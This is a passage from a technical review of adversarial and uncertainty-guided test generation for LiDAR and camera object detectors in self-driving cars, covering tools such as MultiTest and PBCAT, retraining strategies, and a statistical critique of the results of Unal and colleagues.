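The researchers also trained on scans of ordinary game traffic, without looking for failures. Adding 8,585 game scans to 8,057 KITTI scans raised the IoU for car points on real KITTI scans from 57.1% to 66.0%. Precision rose from 58.9% to 69.6% while recall fell slightly, so most of the gain came from fewer false car points. Training on game scans alone gave only 29.0%. The game scans had no intensity, the strength of the reflected pulse, so the researchers removed it from the real scans too. With intensity, the real scans alone had reached 64.6%, so the network trained with game data beat the best one without it by only 1.4 points. A developer who inserts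 objects into scans has to give them realistic intensity values or train without intensity, which is a useful signal.

Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, built a tool called MultiTest, which inserts cars into real KITTI recordings. It alters the LiDAR scan and the camera image together:

1. A segmentation network finds the road points, and the program builds a road surface from them. It picks a position and heading on that surface.
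2. The program rejects the position if the new car's box contains any existing object.
3. It casts laser rays at one of 1,674 car models, using the settings of the original sensor. It drops a few of the resulting points and adds slight noise to the rest.
4. It renders the same car from the camera's position and adjusts the colours to match the photograph.
5. It removes the LiDAR points behind the new car and lets the car cover only objects that are further away in the image. If the car hides more than 90% of another object, the test ignores that object.
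6. It runs the detector and keeps the new scene if the errors have become worse.

The program tries up to five positions per car and adds up to three cars per scene. In step 5, it uses the distance to each object's centre to determine which object covers which in the image. This can fail for long vehicles because a car next to the rear of a lorry may be nearer than the lorry's centre but still partly hidden by the lorry's rear end. Comparing distances pixel by pixel would be safer.

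The fitness in step 6 adds up three kinds of error:

F = 0.5 · F_missed + 0.25 · F_false + 0.25 · F_box

A missed object counts more the closer it is, and a false detection counts more the closer it is and the higher its confidence. F_box is 1 minus the lowest IoU among the detected objects. For example, if the sensor's range is 100 metres, a car missed at 20 metres adds 0.8 to F_missed, and a false car at 50 metres with a confidence of 0.6 adds 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.3 to F_false. If the lowest IoU is 0.7, F_box is 0.3, and F is 0.55.

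Gao and colleagues tested five systems: three that combine camera and LiDAR, one that uses only camera, and one that uses only LiDAR. Compared with the original scenes, average precision fell by 10.2 points when MultiTest inserted cars at random and by 20.6 points when the fitness guided insertion. Both figures are averages over the five systems and over image and 3D boxes. Some of the drop with random insertion may come from the inserted cars looking artificial, but that affects both versions.

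For retraining, the researchers generated 1,000 scenes per system, added 200 of them to the KITTI training data, and tested on the other 800. Average precision rose by a mean of 24%. The 200 training scenes and the 800 test scenes came from the same generator and the same collection of car models, so this result doesn't show that the systems would detect more real cars.

### Altering the camera and LiDAR together

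Many self-driving cars combine camera and LiDAR data before detecting objects. If a program adds a car to the LiDAR scan but not to the camera image, the system has to resolve a conflict between the two sensors. This is a valid test of how the system handles a failing sensor, but a poor measure of how well it recognises cars. There is also no correct label for a car that appears in only one sensor's data.

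Whether a change must appear in both the image and the point cloud depends on what each sensor measures. A new, moved or deformed object must appear in both. Recolouring a cone or darkening the image leaves the positions of the LiDAR points unchanged. Fog affects both, so both formulas should use the same density β. The 2018 generator couldn't do this because changing the game's weather altered only the image.

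Gao and colleagues measure agreement by drawing a box around the inserted object's LiDAR points, projecting it onto the image, and computing its IoU with the object's box in the image. They compared MultiTest with simpler methods, including two single-sensor tools run side by side. They also scored realism with the Fréchet distance, which compares the feature vectors that a pretrained network produces for real and generated data. For a single feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

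(μ_real − μ_generated)² + (σ_real − σ_generated)²

so lower is better.

| Method | Image distance | LiDAR distance | Agreement between sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a car from another recording, random position | 106.1 | 148.2 | 0.31 |
| Copy a car, position on the road | 107.6 | 115.6 | 0.30 |
| Simulate both sensors, random position | 91.3 | 111.1 | 0.83 |
| Two single-sensor tools | 65.6 | 133.6 | 0.01 |
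| MultiTest | 86.9 | 88.9 | 0.82 |

The two single-sensor tools made the most realistic images but almost never put the car in the same place in both sensors' data. Their images were more realistic at least partly because they added one car per scene, since MultiTest scored 62.5 when it did the same. Placing cars at random and simulating both sensors gave the best agreement between them, even though this could put cars on pavements. Agreement between the sensors doesn't show that a scene is realistic, so a developer needs to measure both agreement and realism.

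The Fréchet distance also describes a whole collection of scans, so one impossible scan among a thousand barely changes it. A program can check a single scan for points that lie on no ray, rays with two points, and points behind a solid surface. These checks don't use a neural network, so unlike the filters for generated camera images, they can't discard a valid scan just because it is hard to recognise.

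### Where an uncertainty score would enter

These searches use loss, confidence or known errors as a guide. LiDAttack searches for low confidence in the right class or high confidence in a wrong one, MultiTest searches for missed and false detections, and the attacks with gradient access in LiDAR-SHIELD maximise the detector's loss. Only Unal and colleagues' search on cropped LiDAR objects includes uncertainty in its cost function.

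Switching LiDAR-SHIELD from a loss function to an uncertainty score would take little programming, because the developer supplies the function when connecting the detector, which runs as a separate service. The shifting attack would then become an uncertainty-guided search, and the removal attack would delete the points that most influence the score instead of those with the largest loss gradients.

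MultiTest would need a new rule in step 6 that keeps a position if it raises the detector's uncertainty about the inserted car. As in the search over fog densities, a missed car should get the highest possible score. The program should use the same random noise for every position, or it may choose a position because of the noise. It also needs a limit on how much of the inserted car is hidden. MultiTest ignores existing objects that are more than 90% hidden, and without a similar rule for the inserted car, a search for uncertainty would tend to place it behind a wall.

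The choice of score matters more when generating scenes than when selecting existing ones. A search that moves points freely could raise a feature density score simply by producing scans that violate the laws of optics. Feature density is safer when a ray caster produces every scan, though simulation artefacts may still affect the score.

Inserting objects also needs far fewer detector runs. MultiTest tries at most 15 positions per scene, so six dropout passes for each would take up to 90 runs. LiDAttack tests 20 candidates in each of 1,000 generations, which takes 20,000 runs for one object, not counting annealing. Six passes per candidate would raise that to 120,000.

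## Retraining on the hard inputs

Once the hard inputs have passed their checks, the developer's main decisions are which weights to start training from, whether to mix in the original data, how many hard inputs to use, and whether to generate them once or repeatedly.

### Choosing a training set-up

As in the selection loop, the developer can continue from the trained model's weights, which saves computing time, or train from scratch, which gives old and new data equal influence. For detectors, the developer can also start from a backbone (the part of the network that extracts features from an image) already trained on adversarial images. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, found such backbones essential for robustness and concluded that earlier defences for detectors had given a false sense of security.

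Training on the hard inputs alone is quick, but the model may get worse at ordinary scenes because it no longer trains on them. Mixing in the original data reduces this risk. The developer can choose the share of hard frames in each batch, regardless of how many hard frames there are in total. Suppose there are 10,000 ordinary frames and 500 hard ones. A random batch of 32 contains about 1.5 hard frames on average. If every batch instead has 24 ordinary and 8 hard frames, the model trains on each hard frame almost seven times during one pass through the ordinary data, so it may start to memorise them.

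Stored hard inputs also go stale as the model learns, so it helps to repeat the search after each round. This pseudocode combines mixed batches with repeated generation:

```
model = original model
hard = empty set
for each round:
    new = search for hard versions of training recordings, using model
    new = inputs in new that pass the sensor, visibility and label checks
    add new to hard
    candidate = copy of model
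    for each training step:
        batch = 24 ordinary inputs + 8 inputs from hard
        update candidate to lower its loss on batch
        every 500 steps:
            score candidate on ordinary validation data
            score candidate on hard validation data
            save candidate and both scores
    best = saved version with the highest hard score, among those whose
           ordinary score is at most 0.5 points below the original model's
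    if there is no such version, or it hardly beats model on hard data:
        stop
    model = best
```

The hard validation data should come from validation recordings, and the program should regenerate it for each serious candidate. Otherwise the candidate is tested only on inputs chosen to be hard for its predecessor. The 0.5-point limit on losses is measured against the original model in every round, because small losses could add up if each round were compared only with the previous one.

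### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training takes repetition to its limit by generating new inputs at every training step. It looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where f_θ is the model, L is its loss, and δ is a change within the budget ε. The inner maximisation finds the most harmful change to each input for the current weights. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those altered inputs. In practice, the inner search usually takes a few gradient steps and finds only an approximate maximum.

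Retraining on a fixed set solves an easier problem, because δ stays the same while θ changes. A linear classifier with two input values shows what can go wrong. It computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is correct if the result is positive. The original input is (1, 1), and each value may change by up to 0.5.

| Weights | Result on the original | Result on the stored hard input (0.5, 1.5) | Worst result within the budget |
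|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining: (2, −1) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| After retraining, version A: (−1, 2) | 1 | 2.5 | −0.5, at (1.5, 0.5) |
| After retraining, version B: (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1, at (0.5, 0.5) |

Both retrained versions classify the original input and the stored hard input correctly. Version A is as easy to attack as the model was before retraining, but in a different direction, and training on a fixed set of hard inputs does not penalize this weakness. A new search would find the input (1.5, 0.5), and training on it would push the weights towards version B.

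Attacking every image afresh each time the model sees it protects better than training on a fixed set of hard images, but it takes far more computation. Training on 10,000 images for 50 passes takes 500,000 forward and backward computations. Making 1,000 fixed hard images with 20 gradient steps each adds 20,000, and training on them adds 50,000. Fresh attacks with 20 steps each add 10 million, so training takes 21 times as much computation as it would without them. If the search maximises variance over ten dropout passes, the search takes about ten times as much computation.

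A fixed set has the practical advantage that people can inspect it. Nobody can review millions of temporary inputs, so the search itself must ensure that they are valid, for example by moving LiDAR points only along their rays.

Replacing the inner loss with an uncertainty score also changes the problem. The inner search then maximises uncertainty, while the outer search minimises the loss on the inputs it finds. If the largest loss within the budget is low, the model does well on every permitted change. A low loss at the most uncertain input doesn't guarantee this, because the model may make a confident error elsewhere within the budget.

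### A comparison of orderings and configurations

*Guiding the retraining of convolutional neural networks against adversarial inputs* (Durán et al., 2023) tested several of these choices on five image datasets. The closest to driving was the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 39,208 photographs of signs in 43 classes. The others were CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Intel, which has 17,034 photographs of scenes in six classes. All the models were small convolutional networks that classify a whole image, so the experiment doesn't cover detection.

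The researchers chose some images from each training set and altered a third of them with each of three attacks: the fast gradient sign method; the basic iterative method, which repeats the first method in smaller steps; and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The altered images made up 11% to 21% of the combined training set.

They then retrained the networks in three configurations: from scratch on original and altered images, from the original weights on the same mixture, and from the original weights on altered images only. In each configuration they ordered the images six ways: by DeepGini, by softmax entropy, by each of two surprise scores, by neuron coverage, and at random. One surprise score measures distances between features, and the other estimates how likely the features are given the training data. For each ordering they trained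 20 versions on growing shares of the list, always restarting from the same initial weights, and reported the most accurate version.

The test data contained every original test image and an attacked copy of each. The table gives the best accuracy among the six orderings.

| Dataset | Before | From scratch, mixed data | Original weights, mixed data | Original weights, altered images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
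| GTSRB | 84.8% | 97.5% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| Intel | 68.7% | 75.6% | 74.0% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.7% | 66.9% | 66.0% | 65.3% |
| MNIST | 97.7% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.4% | 90.7% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Training from scratch gave the highest accuracy on three datasets, but Durán et al. recommend starting from the original weights with mixed data because this was nearly as accurate and usually needed fewer images. With softmax entropy, for example, the best sign classifier used 35% of the images when it started from the original weights and 45% when trained from scratch. Retraining on altered images alone worked surprisingly well, given that there were only 3,000 to 7,000 of them, but accuracy rose and fell as the number of images grew, so the researchers consider this approach unstable.

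The next table compares the six orderings in the recommended configuration. The share of images that the best version used is in brackets.

| Ordering | GTSRB | Intel | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 96.1% (35%) | 74.0% (74%) | 64.3% (55%) | 99.1% (25%) | 90.9% (75%) |
| DeepGini | 95.8% (25%) | 73.0% (94%) | 65.2% (70%) | 99.2% (25%) | 90.6% (50%) |
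| Surprise, distance | 95.7% (10%) | 72.4% (94%) | 66.0% (30%) | 98.8% (40%) | 90.9% (40%) |
| Surprise, likelihood | 94.5% (50%) | 73.5% (98%) | 65.3% (100%) | 98.7% (100%) | 90.1% (100%) |
| Neuron coverage | 94.3% (100%) | 72.8% (89%) | 63.6% (95%) | 98.6% (100%) | 89.4% (100%) |
| Random | 94.0% (84%) | 73.8% (98%) | 64.1% (60%) | 98.7% (100%) | 89.2% (65%) |

Entropy or DeepGini gave the best accuracy on four of the five datasets, once in a tie with the distance-based surprise score. Across all three configurations, the researchers count 11 wins for uncertainty in 15 comparisons, including two where an uncertainty score was 0.1 points behind the winner. The distance-based surprise score needed the fewest images on three datasets, but it took 2 to 39 minutes to compute. Both uncertainty scores took less than a minute on every dataset, the likelihood-based surprise score took 1 to 9 minutes,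 and neuron coverage took 71 minutes to almost seven hours. These times exclude retraining.

Ordering images by entropy instead of at random raised accuracy by an average of 0.9 points in the recommended configuration and 0.3 points when training from scratch. When training on altered images only, it lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 points, mainly because random order did better on CIFAR-10. Many of the individual differences are too small to trust. An accuracy of 74% on Intel's 6,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.6 points from sampling alone. The researchers also picked the best of the 20 versions by its score on the test set, which inflates every result. They made the test images with the same three attacks as the training images.

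The savings are less certain than they appear from the shares of images used. A developer can't know in advance that 35% of the images is the best amount, and finding out took 20 training runs. The ordering also doesn't reduce the number of adversarial images to generate, although Durán et al. suggest it does, because the program scores those images after making them. And since accuracy covers original and attacked images together, readers can't tell from the tables whether the networks got worse at the originals.

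In an earlier preprint with the same title, Durán, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues (2022) instead recommended surprise scores, again with retraining from the original weights. They compared these scores only with neuron coverage and random order, on two datasets and with one attack. The later preference for entropy and DeepGini comes from adding those two scores to the comparison.

### Adversarial training of camera and LiDAR detectors

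In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed recent results for a camera detector. They trained Faster R-CNN on everyday photographs from COCO and tested how well it found people. At each training step, they added faint noise to the whole image and gave each object a 50% chance of receiving a stronger adversarial patch. They divided each patch into 64 squares and kept the half with the largest loss gradients.

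The patch goes at a random position inside the object's box. If the position were fixed, the detector could work out where the box is from the patch, and learn to locate the patch instead of the person. The same problem could arise if a developer always pastes a new object into the centre of a box.

The table shows average precision for people at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The patch attack uses a printed picture, while the two clothing attacks cover most of the person's clothes with a pattern. The clothing attacks have their own clean baseline because the researchers tested them on rendered people.

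| Training | Clean photographs | Patch attack | Clean rendered scenes | Clothing attack 1 | Clothing attack 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Noise only, ordinary backbone | 92.3 | 54.6 | 89.4 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| Noise only, adversarially trained backbone | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Noise and patches (PBCAT) | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

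PBCAT reduced precision on clean photographs by only 0.8 points and more than doubled it under the patch attack. The second and third rows support the advice about backbones, although the two methods also differ in other ways. PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for noise only. PBCAT avoids the 21-fold increase in computation by reusing each batch eight times and computing the gradients for the weights and the perturbation together.

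In the same study, when the program kept random squares of the patch instead of those with the largest gradients, precision fell from 77.6 to 59.0 under the patch attack and from 56.4 to 47.0 under the second clothing attack. This supports choosing hard changes over arbitrary ones, although the program used the loss rather than an uncertainty score to find them.

*SABER* (2025) includes a smaller experiment that is closer to the fixed-set procedure and uses driving data. The detector, BEVDet, finds objects in 3D from the six nuScenes cameras. The researchers replaced 10% of its training data with images altered by projected gradient descent and continued training for two passes. They then attacked the retrained detector by placing cylinders with an adversarial shape and pattern next to vehicles, an attack not used in the retraining.

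| Test scenes | mAP before retraining | mAP after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.309 | 0.284 |
| With plain grey cylinders | 0.263 | 0.237 |
| With adversarial cylinders | 0.130 | 0.147 |

After retraining, the detector's mAP fell by 0.025 on clean scenes and rose by 0.017 under attack. Plain cylinders also lower mAP, partly because they hide objects, so the additional drop caused by the adversarial design is a fairer measure. That drop shrank from 0.133 to 0.090. Even this reduction probably overstates the protection, since the researchers designed the cylinders against the original detector and didn't adapt them to the retrained one.

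Changing the network's design is an alternative to relying on training data. RobustDet, for example, estimates whether an image is adversarial and uses different weights depending on the result. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that RobustDet beat two older adversarial training methods on both clean and attacked images, but that its mAP under attack was at least 20 points below its clean mAP.

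The argument for retraining LiDAR detectors is based more on their weaknesses than on measured improvements. Chandorkar and colleagues found that altered points caused errors even on objects close to the car, and they recommend adding adversarial data to training. *INTACT* (2025) proposes training LiDAR perception with an adversarial curriculum, which moves from easier to harder inputs. The retraining experiment in *LiDAttack* doesn't show whether retraining lowered performance on unaltered scans.

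### Conflicts between class loss and box loss

A detector's training loss combines a class term and a box term:

L = L_class + λ · L_box

A car's box depends on its exact position and its class doesn't, but the class and box losses both update the same backbone. Suppose two shared weights have gradients of (3, 1) for the class loss and (−1, 0.5) for the box loss. With λ = 1, the combined gradient is (2, 1.5). A training step of size 0.01 in the opposite direction lowers the class loss by about 0.075 and raises the box loss by about 0.013, so the total loss falls even though the boxes get worse.

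The same conflict arises in the search for hard inputs. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026), which is about removing hidden triggers from detectors, argues that maximising the full loss disturbs box positions unnecessarily when the aim is to change an object's class. Its method therefore maximises only the class loss of the predictions that match the target object.

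Maximising only box error has the opposite weakness. In a pilot experiment in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), this lowered IoU to about 0.6 but left confidence high enough for the detector to keep reporting the object. A box with that IoU counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but as an error at KITTI's threshold of 0.7 for cars.

Developers who use uncertainty to guide the search should therefore generate some inputs that raise class uncertainty and others that raise position uncertainty. During retraining, they should record the classification and box losses separately. If the box loss rises while the total loss falls, a larger λ or more inputs whose objects are hard to locate may help.

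### What can go wrong during retraining

Four problems are common enough to plan for, and each appears differently in the training record.

| Problem | Sign in the training record | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of clean accuracy | The ordinary validation score falls as the hard score rises | Use fewer hard inputs per batch, lower the learning rate or stop earlier |
| Forgetting of ordinary scenes | The overall score holds, but the model fails on objects it used to get right | Add more of those scenes to each batch, or combine the old and new models |
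| Fitting one kind of alteration | The score rises for that alteration but not for others | Mix alterations and vary their position and strength |
| False labels | The loss on some hard inputs stays high, or falls only late in training | Review those inputs, then remove or relabel them |

Clean accuracy is the easiest to monitor, as the *SABER* result shows, if the developer scores ordinary data separately. Even then, forgetting can go unnoticed because new correct answers can offset new mistakes.

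*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect for 16 methods of repairing image classifiers. Some methods retrain the whole network, while others change only certain layers or individual units. The study kept the repair data separate from the validation and test data. It recorded the share of errors that each method corrected and the negative flip rate, which is the share of all test inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

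One method, Editable Training, corrected 36.5% of a network's errors, but its negative flip rate, the share of all test images that went from right to wrong, was 12.4%. The network had been right on about 65.5% of the images, so out of 1,000 images the repair corrected about 126 and introduced errors on about 124, which left accuracy almost unchanged. For a detector, the equivalent check is to count the objects that the old version found and the new one misses, especially nearby pedestrians and cyclists.

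Methods that retrain the whole network corrected the most errors, 14.8% on average, compared with 7.3% for methods that change individual units and 6.0% for those that change layers. They also had the highest average negative flip rate, at 1.9%. Methods corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy in only 11 of 63 cases, ten of which involved retraining. Repair generally got harder as networks got larger. The Apricot method corrected over 70% of a small digit classifier's errors but only 2.6% of a larger network's errors on a variant of CIFAR-10.

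HUDD, another of the 16 methods, is the closest to the procedure for hard inputs. It groups the inputs a network fails on by the network's internal activity, finds new inputs similar to each group, and retrains the network on them. It was among the best at raising accuracy, but You and colleagues found that it made the networks easier to attack in every setting. A developer who retrains on difficult natural images should therefore check adversarial robustness too.

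Combining the predictions of the old and new models, for instance by averaging their probabilities, can limit these side effects. In an example with a face classifier, this reduced both new errors and vulnerability to attack while keeping accuracy fairly high. A car would have to run two detectors and match their boxes, which takes time and can introduce errors of its own.

The *PBCAT* experiments show a detector overfitting to one kind of alteration. When the researchers trained with square patches alone, precision was 35.4 under the patch attack, slightly below the 37.3 of standard training, and below 2 under both clothing attacks. Adding faint noise over the whole image during training raised the three scores to 72.8, 24.9 and 19.5. A detector retrained only on synthetic fog could fail similarly by learning the look of the fog formula. To notice this in time, the developer needs validation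 data with at least one alteration absent from the training data.

More extreme alterations don't solve the problem. Doubling the patch width from one of the better *PBCAT* settings lowered precision from 78.3 to 63.4 under the patch attack and from 50.8 to 24.6 under the first clothing attack. Li, Zhu and colleagues suspect that large patches destroy too much of the object, in which case the label describes something the detector can no longer recognize.

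Ambiguous inputs from an uncertainty-guided search carry the same risk, and developers can use the loss on each input to help find them. If reviewers' votes give a label of 0.7 cyclist and 0.3 pedestrian, the loss can't fall below 0.61 nats, whereas with the single inherited label it can fall to zero, but only if the model becomes overconfident. A loss that stays high and then drops late in training suggests that the model has memorised the input. Some correctly labelled rare objects follow the same pattern, so a person should check these inputs before any are deleted.

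## Testing whether accuracy and robustness improved

To show whether uncertainty guidance was worth its computing time, a test has to separate the effect of the guidance from the effects of longer training, more inputs and added noise.

### A comparison that isolates the guidance

A fair test is to retrain five copies of the same model for the same number of steps. All five use the original training data, and four also get an equal number of extra inputs, with a different source for each copy.

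| Version | Extra inputs | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training | None | Extra training steps |
| Ordinary data | New labelled recordings | More data of any kind |
| Random noise | Training objects altered at random | Noise in general |
| Loss-guided | Training objects altered to raise the loss | Hard inputs in general |
| Uncertainty-guided | Training objects altered to raise uncertainty | (the version under test) |

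The last three versions should alter the same training objects and pass the same checks. These checks usually reject more candidates from a search than from random noise, so the developer has to replace the rejected ones to keep the numbers equal.

The random noise also has to be the same size as the change made by the uncertainty search. Suppose the search changed a LiDAR object by a Euclidean norm of 10 centimetres. For the control, the program draws a random movement along the laser ray for each point, then multiplies all the movements by one factor so that their norm is also 10 centimetres. If the object had only two points and the random movements were 3 and −4 centimetres, the norm would be 5, so the factor would be 2 and the final movements 6 and −8. Matching each object separately is better than matching the average, because a search may change a few objects a lot and the rest very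 little.

Each version then needs four tests:

- Clean data: unaltered recordings from drives that no version has trained on.
- The generating method: the same uncertainty search, run on test objects and repeated against each version.
- A held-out attack: for example, removing points if the training inputs only had shifted points.
- Natural disturbances: real recordings in fog or rain or with a dirty sensor, or simulated ones if there are too few.

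These invented accuracies show how to read the results.

| Version | Clean data | Uncertainty search | Held-out attack | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training | 80% | 50% | 45% | 60% |
| Ordinary data | 83% | 52% | 47% | 63% |
| Random noise | 81% | 58% | 50% | 64% |
| Loss-guided | 79% | 64% | 58% | 64% |
| Uncertainty-guided | 80% | 68% | 54% | 65% |

Against the uncertainty search, the uncertainty-guided version beats longer training by 18 points, but random noise alone provides 8 of those points. On the held-out attack, it beats random noise by only 4 points, and the loss-guided version does better. In fog it has almost no advantage over random noise, and on clean data, labeling more recordings would have worked better. A paper could still report a large improvement by printing only the first and last rows of the second column.

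Two training runs with identical settings can also differ by a point or more, because batch order and dropout are random. The developer should therefore repeat the whole procedure, including the search, with several random seeds, and compare versions that share a seed. Suppose the uncertainty-guided version beats random noise by 1.2, −0.4, 2.1, 0.3 and 1.8 points over five seeds. The mean is 1.0, but the 95% confidence interval is −0.3 to 2.3, so the advantage could be zero. With ten seeds and the same mean and spread, the interval would be 0.3 to 1.7.

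Varying the seed doesn't show how much the result depends on which streets are in the test set. Frames from one drive resemble each other, so 10,000 frames from 20 drives provide much less information than 10,000 separate scenes would. To estimate this second kind of error, the program can repeatedly draw 20 drives from the test set at random, with replacement, and recompute the difference between the versions on each draw.

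### The experiment by Unal and colleagues

Unal and colleagues ran the whole procedure on driving data, from measuring uncertainty to testing the retrained model. They used 10% of the LiDAR scans in the Lyft Level 5 dataset, because the full set was too large, and extracted the labelled objects from those scans. The nine classes were animals, bicycles, buses, cars, emergency vehicles, motorcycles, pedestrians, trucks and other vehicles. They put 67% of the objects in the training set and 33% in the test set.

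Their main model was a small dense network with layers of 100, 200 and 100 units and a dropout rate of 9%. After training it, they used the genetic search NSGA-II to find noise that raised its uncertainty, added the objects altered by this noise to the training set, and retrained the network. They also tried the method on PointNet, a network designed for point clouds.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Reduction in errors |
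|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense network | About 62% | 73% | About 30% |
| PointNet | About 85% | About 96% | About 73% |

Unal and colleagues report an improvement of "more than 12%" in the abstract of their January 2023 journal version. This means percentage points, since a rise from 61% or 62% to 73% is a relative gain of almost 20%. The starting accuracy is slightly uncertain. The text gives 62%, which would make the gain 11 points, but only a starting accuracy of about 60.9% fits the accuracies and gains listed for all 16 settings in the results table.

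Switching from the dense network to PointNet, without using hard inputs, raised accuracy by about 23 points, roughly twice as much as retraining did. A likely reason is that PointNet ignores the order of the points, while a dense network treats the coordinates as a fixed list and can change its answer when the same points are reordered. A developer with a model as weak as the dense network should probably replace it before generating hard inputs for it.

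### Sixteen settings and one headline

Unal and colleagues tried four values each for the search's weights α (for raising uncertainty) and β (for causing an error), and retrained the dense network for every combination. Arranged as a grid, the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, look like this:

| | β = 0.9 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.9 | +7.3 | +5.9 | +8.0 | +1.5 | +5.7 |
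| α = 0.6 | +7.3 | +12.0 | −0.3 | +4.1 | +5.8 |
| α = 0.3 | −0.6 | +9.7 | −0.6 | +8.2 | +4.2 |
| α = 0.1 | +11.0 | +2.0 | −9.4 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Mean | +6.3 | +7.4 | −0.6 | +3.5 | +4.1 |

The headline figure is the best result from the 16 settings. The average gain is 4.1 points and the median is 5.0, but accuracy fell in four settings.

If the weights had an effect, neighbouring settings should give similar results. But with α at 0.3, the change jumps from −0.6 to +9.7, back to −0.6 and up to +8.2 as β falls. This looks more like random variation between training runs than an effect of β. The standard deviation of the 16 values is 5.6 points. If the weights made no difference and runs varied by that much around an average gain of 4.1, we would expect the best of 16 runs to gain about 14. The best result of 12 therefore isn't evidence that 0.6 is a good value for either weight.

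The lowest α, 0.1, has the lowest mean because of one very bad run (−9.4). Without that run, its mean would be 4.4, in line with the other rows, so the low mean is weak evidence that the uncertainty term was useful.

Even the average gain of 4.1 points is measured against a single original model. If that model came from an unlucky training run, the gains in all 16 comparisons would look larger than they should, and averaging over the settings would not correct this. Retraining the original model several times without hard inputs would have shown how much its accuracy varies from run to run.

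The researchers describe a training set and a test set but no separate validation set. They needed data for scoring when they chose the winning setting, tuned the network with a grid search, and stopped training early. If they used the test set for all three, 73% is too optimistic an estimate of accuracy on new objects.

### Which test data the figures describe

Unal and colleagues don't state whether they measured the accuracies in this table on unaltered or altered test objects. Higher accuracy on unaltered objects would mean that the hard inputs were useful extra training data, while higher accuracy on altered objects would mean that the network had become more robust.

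A single starting accuracy fits all 16 rows, so the researchers probably scored the original network on the same test data each time. If they had altered the test objects anew for each pair of weights, that accuracy would have varied from row to row. The test data therefore probably consisted of either unaltered objects or one fixed set of altered ones. Accuracy on unaltered objects isn't evidence of robustness, and the altered objects in a fixed set may no longer be the hardest ones for the retrained network.

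The results by class are also confusing. For the best setting, the overall precision is 0.76, but the highest precision of any single class is 0.74. An average can't be higher than all of its values, so the two tables must describe different runs or different test data. The class accuracies, which range from 0.64 to 0.76, don't fit the printed formula either. That formula also counts correct rejections, so each object counts as a success for every class that the network rightly ruled out. A nine-class model that gets 73% of objects right would then have an average class accuracy of about 0.94.

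Recall is easier to interpret. The best retrained network had the lowest recall for trucks (0.62) and pedestrians (0.68) and the highest for animals (0.77), so it still misclassified about a third of the pedestrians. Unal and colleagues don't give the recall before retraining, so we can't tell whether it improved for pedestrians.

### Copies of training objects in the test set

Most objects in the dataset are cars. To balance the classes, Unal and colleagues removed some cars and oversampled the other classes by adding copies or near-copies of objects in them. Their workflow diagram shows this step before the split into training and test data. If they followed that order, the same cyclist could be in both sets.

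Suppose the program makes five identical copies of a cyclist and sends each copy to the training set with a probability of 67%. A copy in the test set then has a 98.8% chance (1 − 0.33⁴) of having at least one duplicate in the training set, and the network can get the test copy right by memorising that duplicate. With only two copies, the chance of a duplicate in the training set is still 67%.

Oversampling before splitting the data has inflated results in medical research. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele and colleagues (2020) examined predictions of premature birth and explain that oversampling first rewards a model for memorising samples. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a survey of the most popular oversampling method, mentions more than 20 such studies whose near-perfect scores fell sharply once the data were split first. It also examined 71 papers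 that propose oversampling methods, of which only 34 state that they oversampled just the training data. The mistake is a form of data leakage, which Kapoor and Narayanan documented in 294 papers across 17 fields, according to *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026).

The dense network scored only 73%, so leakage can't have given it most of the answers. PointNet's 96% is more concerning because a larger network can memorise more. Leakage would have helped the original networks too, but the comparison is still unfair because retraining gives a network more time to memorise the copies, which can raise its score even if it learns nothing about new objects. Memorisation could also explain the high recall for animals, since the rarest classes need the most copies, but animals may simply be easy to tell from vehicles.

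Driving data can leak between the training and test sets in a second way. A parked van appears in many consecutive scans, and a random split by object puts some of those scans in both sets. *Using AntiPatterns to avoid MLOps Mistakes* (2021) describes a related problem, temporal leakage, in which a split that ignores time order leaves the two sets strongly correlated. It is safest to divide the data by drive first, then oversample and generate hard inputs from the training drives only. Even separate drives can pass through the same streets. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of how developers check driving datasets, highlights a study that measured this geographic overlap and built new splits without it.

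A developer can check the test set for copies of training objects by finding the nearest training object to each test object. A distance of zero means an exact copy. If accuracy is much higher for test objects with very close neighbours than for others of the same class and size, the overall score probably depends on memorisation.

### The missing controls

Unal and colleagues list a comparison with a state-of-the-art testing method among their contributions but don't report its results. They also don't report results for a model retrained with random noise of equal size, or for one trained for the same number of extra steps without new inputs. Random noise can act as ordinary data augmentation, which often improves a small network with little training data.

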